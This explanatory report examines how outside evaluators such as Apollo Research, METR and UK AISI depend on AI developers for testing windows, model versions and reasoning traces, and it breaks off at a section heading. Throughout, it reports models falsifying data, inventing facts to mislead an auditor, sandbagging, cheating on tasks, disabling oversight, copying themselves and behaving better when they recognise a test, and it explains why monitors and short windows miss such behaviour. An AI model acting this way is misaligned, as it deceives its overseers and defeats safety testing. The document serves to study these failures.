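# How outside evaluators of AI behaviour depend on the developers they test

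## What do outside evaluators need from the developers they test?

AI developers test their new models before releasing them, and since 2023 some have also let outside organisations do so. These few outside evaluators are research groups, several of them non-profits, and government institutes. Some test for dangerous skill in biology or hacking. Others, chiefly Apollo Research and METR, test for troubling behaviour, such as deceiving users, sabotaging the work they assign or evading the people and programs that supervise the model. The public learns their results from the evaluator's own report, if there is one, and from the system card, which is the developer's report on a model's tests and risks.

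*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers increasingly cite outside evaluators' results when they assure governments and customers that a model is safe. It also finds that evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time.

### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries, and a propensity evaluation tests what it tends to do. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, went through both. METR tested its capability by giving it software tasks and estimating its "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. On propensity, Apollo Research's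 *Scheming research*, a running list of what Apollo tested for each system card, reports that the model sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished a task or denied what it had done earlier. Even a time horizon twice as long would not show whether the model will admit to a failure.

Capabilities and propensities also affect success differently. Capabilities are usually scored with item response theory, the statistics behind many school exams. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty b, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)), an S-shaped curve on which more ability never hurts. With propensities, too much can hurt as well as too little. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore extends the curve by giving each task a lower and an upper bound, so that a model does best when its tendency falls between them. For example, if a task calls for a moderate appetite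 for risk, a timid model fails by never committing itself and a reckless one by gambling. In the experiments, models with similar capabilities performed differently because their propensities differed, and these differences were predictable. However, the study covered only four propensities, including risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, which are far removed from sabotage. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests more relevant behaviour by putting models under pressure and offering them dangerous tools. It found that general capability was largely unrelated to how safely a model behaved.

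For some years developers could rely on capability tests alone, because a model's inclinations hardly mattered if it could not do anything dangerous. By January 2025, models were reaching the top of many of the tests that supported this "inability argument", according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, and the researcher Buck Shlegeris expected such arguments to fail within a year. Once a model can do harm, a developer has to show that it would not, or that somebody would catch it if it tried.

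The propensity that worries evaluators most is scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer or user did not intend while appearing to comply. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares it to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and covers his tracks, so that he looks both honest and unusually good at his job. This appearance of honesty also makes scheming hard to test for. If bad behaviour disappears from the tests after training, the model may have stopped scheming or may have become better at hiding it, and its outputs look the same either way.

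Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, also complicates capability tests. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A low score could therefore mean that the model could not do the task or that it did not try, and the second possibility is a matter of propensity. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is another complication because the model may behave better during the test than afterwards. In September 2025, Apollo Research found signs of both in a snapshot (a saved version from one point in training) of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet observed.

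### Who the evaluators are

Apollo Research mainly tests propensities. *About Apollo* names scheming as the danger that Apollo exists to address. Apollo began work in 2023 and became a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its structure, in January 2026 (Apollo Research, 2026). It now also sells software that monitors AI agents. Its list of system-card work has sixteen entries from August 2024 to July 2026, of which twelve concern OpenAI models, three concern Anthropic's and one concerns Meta's. Apollo would therefore lose most of this work if it fell out with OpenAI.

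METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit best known for capability measurements like the time horizon. It also studies whether models can evade monitoring. Redwood Research is a non-profit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI systems. The chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, is from Transluce, another research non-profit. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body in an international network with counterparts in Singapore, Canada and France.

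These descriptions have begun to overlap. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements to bring in Apollo, METR, Transluce and a fourth firm, Goodfire, as embedded evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will cover alignment and monitoring, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, so both will deal with propensities.

### How the practice began

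In early 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals and part of the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. OpenAI let the team query several early versions of GPT-4 but did not let them fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task). It also never gave them the version it later released, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better. Both improvements were relevant to the abilities the team was trying to measure.

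Outsiders soon began to call METR an auditor, but METR replied that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had never claimed to. The tests were informal pilots or research collaborations under a non-disclosure agreement. METR had no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally expected the findings to affect the decision to release. Its main aim was to develop evaluation methods that others, including governments, might use.

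Developers gave outside evaluators little access to unreleased models for more than a year after March 2023. A 2024 review of developers' public statements found one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an evaluator before release, when Google DeepMind gave UK AISI minimal access. Google had also given outside groups several weeks with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and control over its safety filters, which the review at first omitted. Much of what developers called external testing was red-teaming, in which experts each spend perhaps ten hours trying to provoke bad outputs, whereas an evaluation suite may take thousands of hours to build. The list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* jumps from March 2023 to GPT-4o in August 2024, where Apollo's list also begins.

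### Why the developer has to agree

The same METR list sorts evaluations by whether the developer took part. METR labels GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 "partnership", and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 "no company involvement". The Chinese developer DeepSeek did not need to be involved because it published the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Outsiders can reach it only through an interface that the developer opens to them, and before release the developer has not opened it to anyone.

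Evaluators could wait for the public release, and METR sometimes does. Charnock and colleagues give three reasons why this is a poor substitute. Safeguards on a public product can hide the underlying model's capabilities. Query limits can leave an evaluator with too few results for sound statistics. And people are already using the model by then, so a finding of danger comes too late to inform the release decision.

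No statute requires developers to admit outside evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, though the EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use them. A code of practice under the Act requires outside assessors under specified conditions, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes, but it promises them "appropriate" access without defining the term. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concludes that outside evaluation depends on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

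### What the developer supplies

Consent is not a single yes. The developer settles at least five things, and each can be generous or mean.

- Time. The testing window runs from the evaluator's first access to the deadline for findings. Charnock and colleagues describe a range from no time at all before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. A longer window lets evaluators design tests for the particular model, rerun them and fix their own mistakes.
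- A version of the model. This may be an early snapshot, a nearly finished one or the one that the public will get. It may come with its safeguards or without them. A "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, is useful for finding out what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.
- Sight of its reasoning. Recent models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. The evaluator may get this text raw, in summary or not at all.
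- Internal information, such as what the training data contained, how the developer's own tests came out and what safeguards will surround the model in use.
- Permission to publish.

Access to the model's inner workings also varies. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes with the reasoning trace. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model's internal activity and retrain the model. Evaluators mostly get black-box access.

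Developers have reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can work out a model's size and design from next-word probabilities, that an evaluator who serves several companies might carry know-how from one to another, and that the developer's staff must set up and maintain the access. They reply that other industries manage the same risks with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, accepts that assessors need access but wants to give them only the minimum information necessary. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which assessors by default get models that are ready for the public, and get deeper access when an evaluation requires it.

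In a voluntary arrangement, the developer judges what an evaluation needs, and an evaluator cannot easily ask for a document or a model version without knowing that it exists. The disagreement therefore matters even though hardly anyone defends giving evaluators information they do not need.

### One engagement from start to finish

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 followed the usual course. OpenAI's outside assessors first sign an NDA, which allows the company to share confidential material with them. Between them, the GPT-5 assessors then received early versions of the model, a selection of OpenAI's own test results and, for several organisations, the raw reasoning trace.

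METR was among those who could read the reasoning, and it used an AI system to go through the text. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped it judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also revealed many cases of the model cheating on tasks. METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions, and the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. How much this should reassure a reader is debatable, since METR was relying on OpenAI's word, and Charnock and colleagues remark that evaluators often cannot verify the information they receive.

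METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. OpenAI reviewed METR's public report, and Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed what the published text leaves out: details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the reasoning and some context about the interim report. He wrote that these omissions did not affect the conclusions or the tone, and that he thought a review was reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight. OpenAI's system card gave METR's work its own subsection. Apollo ran 26 evaluations on GPT-5, and its own list summarises the results as showing that the model deceives in some scenarios and regularly reasons about what a test is for.

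By June 2026 access had improved. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a second version labelled "railfree", the raw reasoning, a setup guide for outside assessors and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. However, a note at the top of the report says that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post, and it matches the note on METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report from seven months earlier.

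### Three senses of independence

People in this field describe outside evaluation as independent but mean different things by it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives a demanding definition, under which evaluators must be able to choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever provides their infrastructure. They also need the means to run and repeat their tests, and enough stability to continue from year to year. The paper developed this definition to study African evaluation projects and joint tests by government institutes, so it does not assess Apollo or METR, but it suggests a way to break independence into parts.

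Independence over method means that the evaluator decides what to test, how to test it and what the results mean. This is mostly what the Frontier Model Forum means by "methodological independence". Evaluators do fairly well here. OpenAI, for example, describes its outside evaluations as open-ended work in which teams apply their own methods. But a short testing window or a missing reasoning trace can still limit the choice of method, even when no method is forbidden.

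Financial independence depends on who pays the evaluator, and payment does not have to be cash. OpenAI offers to compensate all its assessors whatever the result, and some decline. METR refuses payment for this work but accepts free access and tokens, the units developers use to measure model use. Adan and colleagues would count that as partial control over one's resources, because a provider can withdraw its credits. By contrast, they treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts.

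Independence over publication means that the evaluator can release its findings without the developer's agreement. OpenAI's terms withhold this for work on unreleased models.

An evaluator can have one of these without the others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes earlier audits that were called "external" even though the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes veto unfavourable findings. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol falls somewhere in between, because METR used its own methods and took no fee, but the developer approved the published text. METR needed no such approval for its work on DeepSeek-R1, but nobody at DeepSeek answered a questionnaire for it.

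## What does a short testing window leave unseen?

The testing window is the easiest of the developer's terms to compare across models because it is given in days. It also affects how much evaluators gain from the other terms. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra information about a model is less useful in a short window, because evaluators are unlikely to have time to read and use it.

### What evaluators do with the time

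According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have one to three weeks can often identify only obvious problems. They rely on existing resources, such as public benchmarks and shared collections of prompts, and usually lack the time for new tests.

New tests matter because a model can behave well in one setting and badly in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company's main automated tests did not let the model operate a computer desktop. When a small pilot gave it a desktop with a word processor and a spreadsheet program, Anthropic found kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations. In one case the model wrote instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet. Claude Opus 4.5, which had been on sale since November 2025, gave similar results in the same pilot, so the weakness had existed for at least one release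 before this test found it.

More time also lets evaluators follow up on odd results. Anthropic ran about fifty rounds of twenty automated investigators, and after each round a model used the accumulated findings to propose new directions. The investigators found that Opus 4.6 reliably refused direct requests for help with making controlled substances, but occasionally complied when the same request used a molecular formula or looked like an advanced exam question. A fixed list of direct requests would have produced only refusals. Extra staff cannot fully replace time, because each round depends on the results of the one before.

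Evaluators also need time to read the runs. When METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and human reviewers judged that 14 of them were real cases. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the model's estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to the published 2 hours 42 minutes. The treatment of cheating mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted it as success, and did not consider either number robust.

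The usable part of a testing window can be much shorter than the whole. OpenAI gave METR an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it told METR to treat the second version as final. A day later it warned that a bug might have affected that version and said METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. The results in the published report date from after the warning, except where it clearly refers to an early version. METR did not manage a like-for-like comparison with OpenAI's own agent software. It examined the model's reasoning in only 81 transcripts, though it hoped to cover all its main runs in future.

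### How often rare behaviour goes unseen

Thirty of those 81 transcripts came from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, leak information or let a man die. METR ran each scenario ten times, and the model never took the harmful action.

Suppose a model misbehaves in each run with probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance of n runs without misbehaviour is then (1 − p)^n. The table gives this chance for several values of p and n.

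| True rate of the behaviour | 30 runs | 300 runs | 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 74% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 97% | 74% |

When a behaviour is rare, the chance of missing it depends almost entirely on n × p, the number of times the evaluator should expect to see it. If that number is 3, the chance of never seeing it is about 5%. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once therefore needs about 3/p runs, which is 300 for a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs and 3,000 for one that occurs in 0.1%. This approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, when p is small, that of 1 − p is close to −p.

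METR's thirty runs could therefore rule out that the model takes the harmful action as often as one time in ten, if the three scenarios are treated as interchangeable. Thirty runs are too few to show much about whether it does so one time in a hundred. METR drew no confident conclusions from such a small sample, and it was looking mainly for signs of sandbagging because it had decided not to assess the model's alignment. Rare behaviour still matters once a model is in wide use, since a model that misbehaves in one run in a thousand would do so about a thousand times in a million runs.

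Real tests are usually weaker than the formula suggests, because the runs are not independent. If a model always misbehaves in 1% of possible scenarios and never in the others, an evaluator who runs 300 different scenarios once each will miss the behaviour about 5% of the time. An evaluator who has time to build only ten scenarios and runs each of them thirty times will miss it about 90% of the time, even though the number of runs is the same. Building a new scenario takes much longer than repeating an existing one.

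Missed detections have the same effect as doing fewer runs. In an earlier test, METR's monitor caught 79% of the artificial sandbagging examples. At that rate, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs would be detected in 0.79% of them, and the chance of finding nothing in 300 runs would be 9%, compared with 5% for a monitor that catches every case.

Developers can run far more tests than outsiders. Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4.6 covered about 2,400 investigations. If these had been independent, the audit would have had about a 9% chance of missing a behaviour that appears in 0.1% of investigations. They were not fully independent, because Anthropic ran about 770 starting instructions three times each. Anthropic also warns that its average scores do not distinguish rare, severe behaviour from frequent, mild behaviour, so it includes more detailed charts in an appendix.

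### When the model recognises the test

In the formula, p is the rate at which the model misbehaves during tests. If the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, p will be lower than the rate in ordinary use, and extra runs will not remove the difference.

Suppose a model would misbehave in a share p of real situations, but it recognises a share r of its tests and behaves well in all of those. Evaluators then see misbehaviour at a rate of p(1 − r). If p is 1% and r is 90%, the model misbehaves in only 0.1% of test runs, and there is a 74% chance that 300 runs will show no misbehaviour. If the model recognises every test, more runs won't help, because a dangerous model and a harmless one would produce the same results.

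Models' ability to recognise tests can be partly measured. UK AISI tested an early version of Opus 4.6 for Anthropic and asked it to pick out tests. Shown one test conversation and one real one, the model identified the test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Shown a single interaction, it recognised the interaction as a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% and 15% for the two older models. These figures do not measure how often the model suspects a test when nobody asks, or whether the suspicion changes its behaviour. UK AISI still warned that evaluation awareness complicated its results. It also noted that a model might sabotage extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident of not being caught.

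More time can still help if evaluators use it to make tests harder for the model to recognise. They need new scenarios that are closer to real use and a way to check whether the model recognises them as tests, often by reading its reasoning.

### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave Apollo an early version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. According to a short account that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed in Anthropic's system card, Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment. However, the model showed high levels of "verbalized evaluation awareness", meaning that it often said it thought it was being tested.

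Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It expected these to take a significant amount of time to develop, and decided not to give any formal assessment. According to the account, the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic added that the engagement had not produced conclusive results and that it remained interested in testing with Apollo and others.

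Apollo's reasoning follows from the arithmetic above. Clean results are evidence of good behaviour only to the extent that a badly behaved model would have been less likely to produce them. A badly behaved model that keeps remarking that it is in a test might well produce them too. But misbehaviour is informative even when the model suspects a test. This may be why Apollo, which saw sandbagging in Claude Sonnet 4.5, could report findings on the model in September 2025 after less than a week of access.

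Evaluation awareness made Apollo's existing tests uninformative, and Apollo said it did not develop better ones because it lacked time. Nobody knows whether better tests would have worked, so it is hard to say how much of the outcome was due to the short window. Puzzlingly, UK AISI found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of the two older models. Apollo published no figure, and the system card does not explain why the two groups' findings differ. They used different scenarios, and Apollo's may have been easier to recognise as tests.

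Anthropic released the model without Apollo's assessment. Anthropic based its conclusions about alignment mainly on its own tests and said UK AISI's results largely corroborated them. UK AISI had spent three working days testing whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage but said it had tested only a limited number of scenarios.

Apollo Research has continued to assess models that recognise tests. Opus 4.6 is still the only model on its running list of system-card work for which it declined to give a formal assessment, and the list has findings on four later models. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo reported no evidence of substantially higher risk than in the comparison models. This is a weaker claim than saying that a model is safe, and easier to support in a short time, but the comparison would miss a problem that all the models hide equally well.

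### Windows on the record

There is no public register of testing windows. Developers mention some in system cards, and evaluators mention others in their reports. miclchen collected many of them in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for the research and checking some entries by hand. The table below combines that collection with the documents already discussed and METR's (2026) summary of its work on Claude Opus 5.5. US CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of UK AISI, and SecureBio is a biosecurity group.

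| Model and release | Evaluator | Documented window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen, from OpenAI's system card |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | most of the work in one week | miclchen, from METR's report |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | miclchen, from both |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks | miclchen, from METR's report |
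| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo, UK AISI | less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen, from Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | one week | miclchen, from Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
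| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | one week | miclchen, from Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | length not stated; first access 12 days before release | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen, from OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | not stated | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | METR |

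These figures are not strictly comparable, because some count days of access and others count days of work. An evaluator who gets access a week before launch has less than a week to test, since the findings are due before the launch. miclchen reports that Apollo had less time with Opus 4.6 than the twelve days in the table. Outside evaluators also tested many other models, but nobody published how long they had.

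The usual benchmark for a testing window is 20 business days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least that long as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, and AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says that 20 business days are often necessary for substantially new systems. GPT-5's window comes closest of those in the table, since METR first had access four weeks before the release. The other windows with a stated length are well short of the benchmark, and several are less than half as long.

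In 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing, but the record for outside evaluators is more mixed. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, a week with GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and three weeks with GPT-5 that summer. Earlier, OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023, and GPT-4o's red-teamers began about two and a half months before launch. Those experts were mostly red-teaming, so their periods of involvement cannot be compared directly with an evaluator's testing window.

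A longer window does not necessarily mean more testing for propensities. METR spent its ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly on a fixed budget. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research. It called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to assess the model's alignment.

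### Why developers keep windows short

Developers find short windows convenient, and some of their reasons are good. Charnock and colleagues write that long evaluations take up staff time and may delay a release. Models also change in the last weeks before release, so an evaluator who starts 20 business days early may test a version too different from the one the public gets. The bug notice in the middle of METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that this can happen even within two weeks. A developer could avoid the problem by finishing the model and holding it for a month, but it would have to accept the delay.

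Developers' own teams work to the same deadlines. Anthropic reports that, under time pressure, it used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that tested the model and to analyse the results. Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, since it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous, coherent goals. But it warned that with more capable models, teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

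Developers can also point out that testing does not stop at release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first released the model to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, at the US government's request, and planned general release in the following weeks. OpenAI says that it worked with expert organisations during the preview to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and calls the period before general release its most extensive evaluation yet. Such a preview gives testers more time while few people can use the model. However, the testing that OpenAI describes here was mostly about whether users could misuse the model. More testing of safeguards does not show whether the model itself would deceive or sabotage.

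Outside scrutiny can also continue after a full release. Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's capacity for sabotage on 10 February 2026, five days after launch. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version and published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the model's release. By then Anthropic had given METR a revised report, and METR expected the public version to change accordingly. METR's broader risk-assessment exercises take even longer. According to METR, the latest ran from August to October 2026.

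This approach makes some sense, since some questions take months to answer. Late findings can correct a report or influence the next model, but they cannot inform the decision to release this one. METR has also argued since January 2025, according to its *Updates*, that testing before release comes too late for some dangers, because a developer may already be using the model internally. On that view, a longer window just before launch would help but would still start too late.

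Reusing existing tests is the other way to save time. It also makes results comparable across models. UK AISI could say that Opus 4.6 refused safety research less often than its predecessors only because it had given the earlier models the same tasks. But a test suite that missed a behaviour in the last model is likely to miss it in the next one, as with the computer-desktop weakness in Opus 4.5. Old suites also become less useful, because public test answers may get into the training data and strong models can score near the top of the scale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, even though they were testing public models without a release deadline.

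Deeper access could make up for some of the missing time. With next-word probabilities, evaluators can often estimate how likely an answer is without sampling hundreds of responses. For a one-word choice, they would see a 0.1% chance of the bad answer immediately. For sabotage that takes dozens of steps, they would still need to think of the scenario and run it. Charnock and colleagues treat deeper access as only a partial substitute for time, and add that evaluators typically need more time to use it.

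## What is lost when evaluators cannot read the model's reasoning?

In one of Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5 works for an organisation that regulators could shut down. It takes measurements with one tool and reports them to an auditor with another. In one run it reported a false temperature for a refrigerator. Someone who compared the measurement with the report would see that they differed, but not whether the model had misread the number, confused two appliances or lied.

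Apollo Research reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 invented a "backup refrigerator" that the task never mentioned and made up a temperature for it. The reasoning trace made it very unlikely that this was a mistake. In other runs, the model wrote an excuse for distorting information but recognised elsewhere in its reasoning that this was deceptive.

Evaluators who cannot read the model's reasoning can still learn something about its intent by changing its motive. When Apollo told GPT-5 that its goal was the only thing that mattered, false reports rose from 3.4% of runs to 21%. More insistent instructions should not make misreadings six times as common, so many of the extra false reports were probably deliberate. But this comparison takes many runs and a scenario in which the motive can be varied, and it does not identify which false reports were lies.

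Sandbagging is harder to infer from behaviour than highly destructive acts are. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model released that September, such acts are usually incriminating in themselves, but a monitor that sees only actions can find it difficult to tell whether a model is underperforming strategically or lacks the ability.

The same document describes a test in which UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges to see whether it would attack targets outside the permitted scope. Astra often asked the user for permission, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Its actions alone were consistent with mistaking these messages for approval, but in some cases the raw reasoning showed that Astra had recognised them as automated.

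### Levels of access

| Access | What the evaluator receives | What can still go unseen |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | Inputs, actions and final answers | Whether a particular bad result was deliberate |
| Summary | A shortened account of the reasoning | Remarks that the summary leaves out |
| Raw trace | The full text that the model wrote before answering | Anything the model did not write down |
| White-box access | The model's internal activity, and sometimes the means to change it | Whatever the tools for interpreting that activity miss |

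A summary is a much poorer source than the raw trace for detecting evaluation awareness. Apollo classified a GPT-5 run as aware if the model showed awareness even once in its reasoning. A summary that condenses several pages into a paragraph could easily omit that one remark, and the evaluator would have no way to notice.

Raw traces also let evaluators check whether a model's outputs match its reasoning. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading relative to its reasoning. Forkast, a news site, reports a similar pattern in GPT-5.6 Sol, which often left strategies out of its summaries for users even though its reasoning described them as cheating.

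### How access has changed

In its 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1, Apollo Research measured behaviour that an evaluator can see without reading the model's reasoning. It lists turning off oversight, attempting to copy the model elsewhere, manipulating data, and denying these actions when asked follow-up questions. Apollo does not mention in its entry how much of o1's reasoning it could read.

By August 2025, OpenAI was giving several of GPT-5's testers direct access to the model's reasoning. It explained that some cases of sandbagging or scheming might be visible only there, which implies that testers who can't read the reasoning could miss them. In June 2026, METR received GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning too.

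Progress has been uneven, though. According to OpenAI, Apollo could not see the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose raw traces METR could read. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could see its reasoning for two of them. Because it had not seen Sol's reasoning, Apollo had no figure of its own for Sol's evaluation awareness, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

This is hard to reconcile with Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, which reports that Apollo found mentions of tests were far less frequent with Sol than with GPT-5.5. Perhaps OpenAI searched the reasoning for Apollo, or Apollo saw only part of it. Either way, Apollo would have been relying on OpenAI for a number it could not check against the full text.

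### What traces show about evaluation awareness

Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by having another AI model search the reasoning traces for remarks about being tested. Apollo's list gives no rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which it found strong awareness, or for Muse Spark, in which it found the most. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes the model labelling scenarios as "alignment tests", naming Apollo Research among the organisations that might be testing it, and reasoning that it should therefore behave well.

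Other published rates vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Model | What the trace contained | Share of runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Reasoning about how the test would be graded | 48% | Apollo Research |
| GPT-5 | Recognition of an alignment test | 14% | Apollo Research |
| GPT-5.5, "xhigh" reasoning effort | Awareness of being evaluated | 27.7% | OpenAI, from Apollo's tests |
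| GPT-6 Astra, "xhigh" reasoning effort | Awareness of being evaluated | 41.1% | OpenAI, from Apollo's tests |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | Awareness of being evaluated | 50.6% | OpenAI, from Apollo's tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | Evaluation awareness in replayed coding tasks from OpenAI staff | 9.6% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark | Any suspicion of an alignment test | 10.9% | Meta |
| Muse Spark | Explicit recognition of an alignment test | 3.9% | Meta |

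The figures for Muse Spark come from Meta's own tests and are separate from Apollo's record rate. Meta found that the model was suspicious in 17.6% of runs on publicly available tests but 1.0% of runs on unpublished internal ones. Meta suggests that the model may have seen discussions of the public tests during training, or that the internal scenarios were more realistic. If the first explanation is right, evaluators who publish their scenarios make them less useful for testing the next model.

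These rates do not show whether awareness changes behaviour. Meta compared runs in which Muse Spark mentioned a test with runs in which it did not, and found a statistically significant difference in three of its alignment evaluations. One of them checks whether a model declines to answer when it should. Muse Spark did so in 86% of the runs where it mentioned a test and 56% of the others. Meta warned that something else could explain both the suspicion and the better answers. Some questions, for example, might be both more obviously a test and easier to get right.

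Apollo ran into this problem with GPT-5. OpenAI's system card reported that the model acted deceptively less often in runs where it recognised a test, which suggested that it behaved well because it knew it was being tested. Apollo then improved its graders, adopted a stricter definition of deception in one scenario and reanalysed 3,110 runs. The overall correlation remained, but it arose because some scenarios were both easier to recognise as tests and less likely to produce deception. Apollo found no significant relationship within most scenarios. In one, GPT-5 was more likely to act covertly when it recognised a test, apparently because it reasoned longer about the ethical conflict in those runs. Apollo withdrew the earlier interpretation, although it still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in tests than elsewhere.

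Editing a model's reasoning gives better evidence of what causes its behaviour than reading it alone. In joint work with OpenAI in 2025, Apollo removed remarks about being tested from the o3 model's reasoning, and the model's rate of covert actions (deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) notes that this experiment is impossible with ordinary access, because the evaluators had to rewrite the model's reasoning as well as read it.

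A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make its misbehaviour harder to interpret. In UK AISI's hacking tests, Astra frequently considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly worked out that they were fake, the tests would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real systems. But UK AISI also noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had gone out of scope after wrongly concluding that parts of their environment were simulated, so a model's belief that it is in a test is not a good reason to dismiss what it does there.

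### When the model does not write its suspicion down

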